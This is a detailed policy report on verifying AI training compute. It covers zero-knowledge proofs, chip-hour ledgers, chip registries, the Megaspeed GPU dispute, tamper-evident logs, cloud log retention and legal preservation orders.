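A verifier could also record the messages that chips send each other during training. If the run can be repeated exactly, a re-run should produce the same messages, which the verifier could compare with the recording. Some recorders could be added to existing data centres without changing the chips, which is their main advantage over certificates and guarantee processors. Because storing all the traffic would be impractical, the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests sampling the network links at random, so that the operator cannot predict which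 link the verifier will record or when.

The most developed design among these sources is for inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would fingerprint all traffic between a data centre and its customers. A separate cluster could then replay the recorded requests and check that the answers match. The device sits where the data centre connects to the outside world, so it would miss messages between chips inside it during training. The paper mentions recorders on the internal network only as a possible addition. A commenter on the LessWrong post recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

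### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A developer can also prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly. The verifier then does not have to re-run anything, trust any chip or see the developer's data.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how these zero-knowledge proofs work in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that stops it from changing them later. It then rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers, and shows that it knows values that satisfy them all without revealing those values. To check a long sum, for example, the verifier sends a series of random challenges, each of which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 challenges, and a developer that cheated would almost certainly fail one of them.

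Checking a proof typically takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. AI chips are built for short, rounded numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that can be 256 bits long. The proof must also account for all the intermediate results, which together take up far more space than the model.

Anthropic's FlashProve, an inference prototype released in November 2026, proves that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one H100, it handles about 110 tokens per second, which is about 72 times slower per GPU than running the same model normally, and 94 times slower at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token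 request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

Anthropic has published machine-checked proofs that the method is sound. But the team does not promise that its paper, the version it proved correct and the code that runs all match, so someone would still have to compare them by hand.

Proving training takes far more computing time. The systems that Xia and colleagues surveyed can prove single steps of a kind of fine-tuning in which the developer adjusts a small add-on to a finished model and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one such step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove on an A100, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A second system reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, for a model of unstated size.

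Proving full training would probably take even more computation per step, because each step changes all the weights and the developer would need a new commitment to them. Even at a thousand times the computation of normal training, proving all of Llama 3.1 405B's training would take about 31 billion chip-hours, or 35 years on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If someone reduced the overhead to FlashProve's 72 times, it would still take about two and a half years.

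A verifier could ask for proofs of only a few randomly chosen steps, but even that still takes too much computing. If proving a step takes a thousand times as much computing as running it, proving 300 of Open-1B's steps would take nearly four times as much as the entire run. Repeating those steps on a trusted cluster would take far less, so for now proofs make sense mainly where the two sides cannot agree on any hardware to trust.

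Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proofs of full training impractical because they require too much computation. They instead prove properties of the finished model, such as how well it predicts text the auditor has chosen. The computation required does not depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, generating the proof takes 131 seconds for the operations it covers, and checking it takes less than half a second. This could be useful if companies agreed to pace their work by pretraining loss, as Pachocki has proposed, because a developer could prove a checkpoint's loss without handing over the weights. The proof would not show how much computing the checkpoint took, or whether the developer had a better one it had not declared.

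## Checking that nothing is missing from the records

A developer could document every step of one training run and still have trained a second model on chips that don't appear in any log. A verifier who checked only the first run's records would find them accurate. Financial auditors have the same difficulty, because they can check a recorded sale against its invoice but have no entry to check when a sale was never recorded.

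*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides an audit of computing into two tasks. The auditor has to check that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using any others. Classifiers, signed reports and re-runs mostly help with the first task. For the second, the auditor needs to know how many chips there are and what each one was used for over time.

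### A ledger of chip-hours

The usual approach is compute accounting, which means explaining every chip-hour in a fleet so that whatever is left over becomes visible. It works like a ledger:

available chip-hours = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder

The verifier works out the left side without the job log, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the period. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 H100-class chips, and over 30 days its records explain 97% of the time:

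| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 64.80 million | 90% |
| Idle time | 5.04 million | 7% |
| Unexplained remainder | 2.16 million | 3% |
| Available | 72.00 million | 100% |

The remainder equals 3,000 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is ten times GPT-3's training compute and about a twelfth of Llama 3.1 405B's. If 3% went unexplained every month for a year, the total would be 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, almost enough to train Llama 3.1 405B.

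A remainder of this size does not prove that anyone hid a run, because schedulers crash, clocks fall out of sync, and technicians remove servers for repair without recording it. It helps to look at how the missing time is distributed. If every chip loses a few minutes between jobs, the logging is probably at fault, but if 3,000 neighbouring chips all drop out of the log for the same three weeks, the gap needs an explanation.

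Idle time needs checking too, because any hour without a recorded job is easy to label idle. Dean and Larsen count hardware as idle if it is a spare chip waiting to replace a failed one, a machine that is down, or a new rack not yet in use. The 7% idle time in the table comes from their example of a company's accounts and is more than twice the remainder. A power meter can show whether supposedly idle racks were working, and the memory puzzles described earlier can test individual chips.

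The ledger can also balance if someone records a training job as inference, because the job's hours still count as declared work. The verifier therefore has to test a sample of the entries by classifying or re-running the jobs. Any mislabeled training that those tests miss will remain recorded as inference.

### How much has to be explained

An operator may not have to explain every chip-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers an agreement that forbids training runs above a certain size. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did and lets the verifier check it. If the verifier can classify enough of the chip-hours as something other than a large training run, too few remain for a forbidden run.

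What counts as enough depends on how long a run could last. For the same 100,000 chips, again at 40% utilisation, and a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the figures are:

| Period | What the fleet could compute | Share of chip-hours to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 90.3% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 96.8% |
| 1 year | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 99.2% |

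The verifier has to carry unexplained chip-hours forward from one month to the next. A remainder of 3% would be acceptable in a single month, but four such months add up to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is over the limit. The operator of a larger fleet would have to explain a larger share of the hours, reaching 99% for a million chips even over 30 days. The verifier should also allow for a hidden run that used faster 8-bit numbers.

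Scher and Thiergart concede that the argument is hard to make with most classification methods, because they are considering a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They therefore look for ways to reduce the number of hours that need classifying, such as excluding chips that are switched off.

One promising idea is to limit the connections between chips. An operator would divide its fleet into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry questions and answers in text, but not the updates that chips must exchange in ordinary large-scale training. A pod of 128 H100s working alone at 40% utilisation would need more than six years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining the network equipment and watching it with cameras, without seeing any code. However,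 a link slow enough to prevent training might also be too slow for services that handle images or video. The limit would also need revising if developers learned to train with less communication.

### Counting the chips

All these percentages depend on the number of chips. If an operator declares 100,000 chips but has 110,000, its ledger can balance and still omit 7.2 million chip-hours a month, more than three times the remainder in the example.

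Sales records are the natural place to start, but they may not identify the final user. NVIDIA sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware explains. Customs records can be used to trace a shipment across a border. A new American rule adds to these records, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

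A registry would bring such records together. Scher and Thiergart propose that data-centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and update the entry when a chip changes hands. They think this is technically possible within a year. New chips are easier to register than the millions already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so registration could begin there.

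The regulator could then check that the number of chips each owner had at the start of the year, plus deliveries, minus those it sold or scrapped, equals the number it has at the end. Inspectors would have to test this by picking serial numbers from the register and looking for the chips, to see whether any are missing, and by picking machines on the floor and looking them up in the register, to find chips that nobody listed. Between visits, cameras and checks at the doors can show whether anyone has moved hardware in or out.

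A site's power supply limits how many chips can run there. Ten megawatts could supply at most about 14,000 H100s at 700 watts each, and fewer in practice because the servers and cooling also need power. If an owner says 30,000 are running at such a site, some must be elsewhere or switched off. The limit is less useful for finding unreported chips, since many sites have power to spare.

Counting chips does not help with a site the verifier does not know about. Even so, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres. Only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips, and satellite images probably cannot show which ones. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips.

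### The dispute over Megaspeed's chips

Counts of the chips held by Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out NVIDIA hardware, have conflicted for more than a year. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by MEXC. More than half were Blackwell chips, but NVIDIA staff who visited the company's data centres saw only a few thousand of those.

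NVIDIA's account changed under questioning. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* reports that the company visited 12 facilities in three countries and declared in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg then compared the figures NVIDIA had given the American government with trade records and found that NVIDIA's figures were 50,000 chips lower. In December, NVIDIA said it had since checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it would not say how many chips the warehouses held. Two of the eight data-centre operators on NVIDIA's list said they had none of Megaspeed's hardware.

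NVIDIA's explanation could be true, since a cloud company may well receive chips before it has anywhere to install them. But an outsider would struggle to test it without a number for each warehouse. The gap is also much larger than the one in the ledger example. If 50,000 H100-class chips ran for 30 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 17 times the 3% remainder. A verifier could have perfect job logs from the 12 facilities and still not know whether those chips had been used.

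Later events have not settled the count. Megaspeed's main landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware. Any hardware that was there must now be running or stored somewhere else. That capacity could have powered at most 98,000 chips at 700 watts each. NVIDIA has declined to say whether it has visited any of Megaspeed's sites again, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said NVIDIA had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs.

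Shipping records also conflict with NVIDIA's internal controls. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after American investigators asked for its sales records, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*. But shipping records obtained by The New York Times show that more than $800 million of NVIDIA hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. NVIDIA has not explained the discrepancy.

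None of this proves that the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies diverting any and says that Singapore closed its investigation without taking action. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is still investigating whether the subsidiary re-exported hardware, and that the country's prime minister has said there is no evidence that any left. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to make a full inventory, but it still hasn't disclosed how many GPUs it owns.

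The inventory will be most useful if the firm starts from the serial numbers of the chips that NVIDIA and its partners shipped, not from Megaspeed's own list. The firm would also have to check every data centre and warehouse at about the same time, so that nobody could count a chip twice. To check stored chips by attestation, inspectors would have to power up a sample.

### Publishing the accounts

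Most AI companies do not publish how they divide their computing between training, research and customers. Lifland proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which companies regularly report this division and outside auditors verify the reports, so that companies can slow AI development and prove to one another that they are doing so. Lifland argues that almost any such promise, even one about safety measures, depends on these disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the promise on chips its auditors don't watch.

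The job database that Dean and Larsen propose, described earlier, belongs to a detailed design for such disclosures that they published a week later, in November 2026. Besides the chip type, chip-hours and dates, each entry would hold further details depending on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
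| Serving customers | Customer's account key, model, number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
| Using models inside the company | Account key, model, number of tokens, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the jobs it watches |

For the last three kinds, the company would also keep transcripts, except where it has promised a customer not to retain them.

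These links between jobs help with reinforcement learning, where a classifier would label much of the work as inference. The company would have to record that work as internal use of a model and then classify it by its purpose. Anything that makes models more capable counts as "capabilities" work, including safety research that has this side effect. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to distinguish from other work, and propose that both AI systems and people sort the jobs.

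In one invented example, 66% of a company's computing goes to capabilities: 64% to research and development, and 2% to customer work that the company later trains on. Another 19% goes to serving customers, 4% to systems that monitor for misuse, and 4% to other research. The remaining 7% is idle. The company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. The report would include an error estimate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, so any unexplained remainder would appear there.

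The company would also describe, for example, 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If one misclassified project used 5% of that computing, the sample would include it about 79% of the time. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%. This tests how the company labels the jobs in its log, but it cannot reveal a job missing from the log.

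Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown, but no audit of this kind has yet tested that figure. They also say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

If the 6% refers to a company's total computing, an auditor could still easily confirm that the company had cut capabilities work from 66% to 20%. But under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen use to estimate the effect of a slowdown, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed. For a fleet of a million H100-class chips, 6% comes to about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a month at 40% utilisation. That is more than enough for a large training run, so a ban on such runs would need more complete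 records.

No AI company appears to have adopted the scheme yet. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes pledges about safety and the monitoring of AI systems, but none about computing accounts. A law could require such accounts, but a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, replying to an earlier version of these ideas, pointed out that no American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation.

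Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is the nearest thing to a public account of an AI company's computing use. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. These figures are in dollars, not chip-hours, and do not separate training from research. An auditor could still check the job log against the total. If the company had paid for far more computing than the log recorded, part of the log would be missing.

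### Runs split among several providers

Every provider's ledger can balance while a large run goes unnoticed, because each provider sees only its own part. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to breaking up a bank transfer into amounts too small to report. They propose that providers pool their records:

1. Each provider screens its jobs on three measures: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that is high on all three counts as training, and a job that is high on one or two counts as possible training.
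2. The providers report these jobs, with an identifier for the customer, to one another or to a regulator.
3. For each customer, an algorithm adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data.
4. If a combined total or rate is above the limit, an inspector looks into it.

The threshold for counting a single job has to be far below the legal limit, or a training run split into smaller jobs would not be counted. For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>. They would set the limit on speed so that a frontier model took at least three or four years to train and was out of date by the time it was finished. At 40% utilisation, about 2,700 H100s would perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three years. Some legitimate customers would exceed that, and inspectors would have to clear them.

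Seferis and Fist argue for this method but did not test it on providers' records. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that they know who their customers are, and that they share reports, which would require cooperation between governments. Adding up a customer's jobs also depends on recognising that customer at every provider. If two subsidiaries of one developer use different providers, the algorithm will not add their jobs together unless someone has traced the ownership.

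Training over slow links weakens the third step, which relies on the parts exchanging data. In experiments from 2023 and 2024 that Seferis and Fist cite, four groups of eight H100s trained models of up to a billion weights with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist argue that a frontier run would still make large transfers at regular intervals even if communication were cut a thousandfold.

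A rough calculation suggests that the regularity of the transfers would be a better clue than their volume. One copy of the updates for a model with 400 billion weights is about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending a copy after each of 100,000 steps would take 80,000 terabytes, and 500 times less is 160 terabytes. A provider could easily see that much in its traffic records, but it's only two or three times the size of a large training dataset, which a customer might have ordinary reasons to move. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts could train with almost no communication and be combined at the end. In that case, they say, verifiers might need attestation by the hardware.

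### Computing that no provider records

Pooling cloud providers' records does not cover developers that own their data centres. A verifier can still count the chips in those data centres from sales records and inspections, but only the developer reports what work the chips did. Google designs many of its own accelerators, so even the records of how many it has are largely internal. The factory that made the chips would be the best outside source for that number.

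Using several kinds of chip adds a smaller uncertainty. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, and does not publish how much of its computing each provides. If a third of the fleet's computing came from a chip whose conversion rate to the common unit was 10% too low, the total would be about 3% too low, which is as much as the whole remainder in the example. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion rates.

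Some of the work behind a model may also take place on another company's chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, gives the example of an outside company that generates training data and sends it to the developer. Even a complete and accurate ledger of the developer's own computing would omit this work. Under the proposals, developers would agree not to buy data generated by outside AI systems, and auditors would have much the same access as trusted employees so that they could check.

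Smuggled chips are missing from the fleet count. SoftwareSeni quotes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. Even the lowest figure is nearly three times the fleet in the ledger example, and the range is too wide to draw up accounts for the whole country. Trade records have revealed only a little of this traffic in detail. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million. By contrast, Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in smuggled chips between April and July 2025 alone.

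The guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could certify that a particular set of chips had never been used to train a model above a certain size, but a verifier would still have to establish that the set included every chip the developer could use.

Neither NVIDIA's sales records nor American export reports cover chips from outside the American supply chain. China makes its own accelerators, and a registry would include them only if China took part. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing by renting chips remotely, much of it in Southeast Asia. Foreign providers' bills and logs could document that fifth. The rest runs on hardware in China, where a foreign verifier could inspect the chips or read the logs only with the government's agreement.

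## Preserving records so that they hold up as evidence

Companies keep operational logs to repair machines and send bills, and often delete them when they no longer need them. A verifier may not ask about them until months later, for instance after an accident involving a model. By then the job log that would explain some missing chip-hours may be gone, or the company may have had time to edit it.

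To rely on a log as evidence, a verifier has to establish four things:

- Completeness: the log covers every machine and the whole period.
- Time: the entries date from when the company says they do.
- Integrity: nobody has changed them since.
- Custody: someone can account for everyone who has held the log and what they did with it.

Compute accounting, described in the last section, is the main way to test whether records are complete. It also helps if the logging software numbers its entries and writes one at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, because missing entries are then easy to notice. Cryptography can provide many of the other protections the records need.

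### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Suppose an operator's log of one job has four entries:

1. 09:00: job 17 starts on 4,096 chips.
2. 12:40: job 17 crashes.
3. 13:05: job 17 resumes from a checkpoint.
4. 18:00: job 17 ends.

In a hash chain, the operator hashes each entry together with the previous hash. If H is the hash function and e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>4</sub> are the entries, then

h<sub>1</sub> = H(e<sub>1</sub>), h<sub>2</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>), h<sub>3</sub> = H(h<sub>2</sub>, e<sub>3</sub>), h<sub>4</sub> = H(h<sub>3</sub>, e<sub>4</sub>)

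Changing the number of chips in entry 1 changes h<sub>1</sub> and therefore all the later hashes. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to date documents.

The chain alone does not stop a dishonest operator from editing entry 1 and recomputing all four hashes, which takes an instant. But if an outsider already holds a copy of h<sub>4</sub>, the edited log will not match it. The outsider has to store only a few dozen bytes, which reveal nothing about the job.

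A chain is awkward when the verifier wants to check just one entry, because it also needs all the later ones to reach the final hash. In a provider's log, most of those would concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

- a = H(e<sub>1</sub>), b = H(e<sub>2</sub>), c = H(e<sub>3</sub>), d = H(e<sub>4</sub>)
- ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)
- root = H(ab, cd)

The operator deposits the root with an outsider. To prove later that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator gives the verifier that entry and two hashes, d and ab. Without seeing the other three entries, the verifier computes c from entry 3, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the deposited root.

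Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to this proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes. Someone who holds d could work out a short entry like entry 4 by hashing every plausible version of it, such as each possible finishing time, until one matched. An operator that wants to keep its entries private should therefore add a secret random number to each before hashing it.

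### What a deposit with an outsider proves

Once a regulator or auditor has a copy of the root, or it is published on a public ledger, the operator cannot edit, remove or insert an entry without producing a root that doesn't match. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers publish the root of their training logs on a blockchain and keep the logs private. Without such protection, a developer could rewrite its logs after training undetected.

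Under RFC 3161, a standard for trusted timestamps, the operator sends a timestamping service a hash of the log, and the service adds the current time and signs both. This proves that the log existed by then, but not that the operator wrote it as events happened. An operator could invent a month of entries in one evening and then have them stamped. If the operator has to deposit a root every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite any entry. As in attestation, a verifier can also send a fresh random number for the operator to include in the next entry, which proves that the operator did not prepare that entry in advance.

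An operator could still keep two versions of its log and give the regulator the root of one and the auditor the root of the other. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, guards against this. Because the logs are public, people can compare the roots they have received. A short "consistency proof" also shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

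Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already offers its customers a hash chain. Its CloudTrail service records actions in a customer's account, such as starting or deleting a machine. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that each hour the service signs a digest file containing the hashes of that hour's logs and the signature of the previous digest. An AWS tool works backwards from the newest digest, checking each log file against its hash. A customer can use the tool to show that it has not altered a log since AWS delivered it, or that AWS delivered no logs in a certain period.

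But AWS makes all the signatures itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this arrangement fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. An outsider investigating AWS would need copies of the digests that someone independent had saved at the time.

Schneier and Kelsey's older method has a similar limit. It protects the entries a computer wrote before an attacker took it over, so an intruder who breaks in on Tuesday cannot secretly change Monday's entries. But a dishonest operator has controlled the computer since the first entry, so there is no earlier, trustworthy period to protect.

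None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the operator wrote it. If the operator falsely labels job 17 as inference at 09:00 and deposits the root at 10:00, every later check will pass, and the same is true of false power readings. Early deposits do make lying riskier, because the operator has to commit to its entries before it knows what an electricity meter, a cloud bill or a whistleblower will reveal, and it cannot adjust the log afterwards to fit.

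A deposited hash does not preserve the log either. If the operator deletes the four entries, the root shows that some log existed, but nobody can recover the entries from it.

### How long the main clouds keep logs

By default, the large clouds keep most of the records their customers can see for a few months at most. AWS gives its retention periods in *GetMetricStatistics* and *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Microsoft gives Azure's on its activity log page and in *Azure Monitor Metrics overview*, cited here in the edition for Microsoft's cloud in China. Google Cloud documents the periods for its audit logs, and *Mastering Log Retention in Google Cloud for Security and FinOps*, a guide from the vendor Binadox, gives the period for most of its other logs.

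| Cloud | Record | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Creating, changing or deleting machines | 90 days |
| AWS | Metrics at intervals of less than a minute | 3 hours |
| AWS | One-minute metrics | 15 days |
| AWS | Five-minute metrics | 63 days |
| AWS | Hourly metrics | 455 days |
| Azure | Activity log | 90 days |
| Azure | Platform metrics | 93 days |
| Google Cloud | Administrators' actions, logins and system events | 400 days |
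| Google Cloud | Most other logs | 30 days |

If an investigator first asked for records 100 days after a 60-day training run began, Azure's activity log would no longer cover the run's first 10 days. AWS's five-minute metrics would cover only the last 23 days of the run, and its one-minute metrics would cover none of it. Its hourly metrics would cover the whole run, and if they included the chips' activity, the investigator could still estimate the training compute. But the power and counter classifiers described earlier need readings at least once a second, and AWS discards readings that frequent after three hours.

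Customers can export their logs or pay to keep them longer, but a customer with something to hide would leave the default retention period unchanged. Providers may keep their own billing and security records for different periods.

Storage cost is a weak reason to delete the most useful readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine counters. At four bytes each, read every second from 100,000 chips, they come to

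9 × 4 × 100,000 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 114 terabytes a year

before compression. A handful of large hard drives could hold that. The chips would cost about $3.4 billion at the average price implied by Megaspeed's import records.

Keeping everything would take far more storage. Meta's diagnostic tool fetches up to about a megabyte from each GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. At a full megabyte each time, a year of this data from 100,000 GPUs would take up 160 to 630 petabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the nine counters.

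In 2021, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to keep far more of their security logs. OMB conceded in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) that storing vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026). For AI training, this experience is a reason to keep a short list of records for a long time: bills, job logs, the nine counters and summaries of network traffic. Data-protection law, which a later section covers, may limit how long a provider can keep the parts of these records that identify people.

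### The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts in Microsoft's cloud. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers had forged login tokens using a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government officials and outside experts, shows how much each victim's knowledge of the intrusion depended on the logs it had.

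The State Department had bought a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual entries in the log, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert went off on 16 June, and the department contacted Microsoft that day. Few if any other victims had the same logs. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, later re-created most of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in MailItemsAccessed.

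The Commerce Department had no such licence and learned of the theft from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then switched on the detailed logging, but it could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. It first told the department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later dated their first access to 6 June. British victims also lacked the detailed logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

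Microsoft's logs also had gaps. It dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept logs for 30 days. It also had no logs showing how the hackers got the key, which may have happened in 2021, and its staff pursued 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It told the Board in November that it had found no such file containing the key, but did not correct the public account until March 2024.

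A verifier could easily end up in the Commerce Department's position. If a provider starts collecting detailed chip readings only after someone raises a suspicion, it will have none from the run in question. The verifier would then have to rely on whatever the company chose to disclose from its internal systems.

In July 2023, soon after the theft, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get the email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled standard retention from 90 days to 180, starting that October. Premium customers get a year by default and can extend it to ten. Some products still leave gaps in the history. For example, a customer who upgrades from the free version of Microsoft's login service sees only the previous seven days.

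The Board recommended that all cloud companies keep logs of access to customers' data, including access by their own staff, for at least six months. For signing keys, it wanted companies to keep logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and to keep some of the most valuable logs for ten years or more. Training records seem closer to the signing-key logs, because a run can take months and people may use the model for years before an incident makes anyone ask how the developer trained it.

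### Ordering a company to keep and produce records

In the United States, investigators can ask a provider to stop deleting records while they apply for permission to see them. Under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code (GovInfo), a provider that receives a government request must preserve the "records and other evidence in its possession" for 90 days. The government can renew the request once, for another 90 days. The request doesn't need a court order, but the government must still meet the usual legal standard before it can obtain the data, according to USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*.

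The rule probably covers workload telemetry on rented chips. It applies to "remote computing services", which federal law defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public, and renting out accelerators seems to fit that definition. The phrase "records and other evidence" is broad enough to include power readings and job logs. The rule doesn't seem to cover a developer's private cluster, which serves only the developer, so investigators would need a subpoena or search warrant instead.

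A preservation request covers only records that already exist, so it can't make a provider start metering a job. If second-by-second readings are deleted after three hours, the request will nearly always come too late. The American Civil Liberties Union also considers many requests unconstitutional. It objects in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* that investigators have companies copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts just in case they need them later.

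Investigators can subpoena basic details such as a customer's name, session times and means of payment. For most other customer records, including telemetry, they would generally need a warrant or a court order based on specific facts. The process can be quick. In the Microsoft case, the hackers had rented a virtual server from an American company. By 21 June 2023, five days after the State Department's alert, the government had served legal process on that company and received a copy of the server's disk.

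A company that is in a civil lawsuit, or can reasonably foresee one, has to preserve relevant evidence. Its lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, which tells staff to suspend routine deletion. This duty can cover telemetry, since the federal rules on lost evidence apply to any electronically stored information. If a company loses data because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can replace the data, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the missing data was unfavourable only if the company destroyed it on purpose.

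A litigation hold binds only the parties to the case, so when a developer expects a lawsuit, its cloud provider may know nothing about it and go on deleting logs on the normal schedule. The developer may have a duty to save whatever logs it can download, but the other side should write to the provider early to ask it to keep the logs, and follow up with a subpoena.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. An authority in one member state can now send an order directly to a provider's representative in another, wherever the data is located. According to Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026), a provider generally has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency, and must preserve data for 60 days if an authority orders it to. Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence Regulation* notes that the customer may not find out in time to object.

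Whether this covers workload telemetry depends on how the Regulation defines data and providers. The Regulation applies to subscriber, traffic and content data, and it defines content as any digital data outside the first two categories, so chip readings should fall into one of the three. It is less clear which companies count as providers. A data-processing service is covered only if storage is a defining part of it. Large clouds plainly qualify, but a company that rents out bare servers with little storage could argue that it doesn't.

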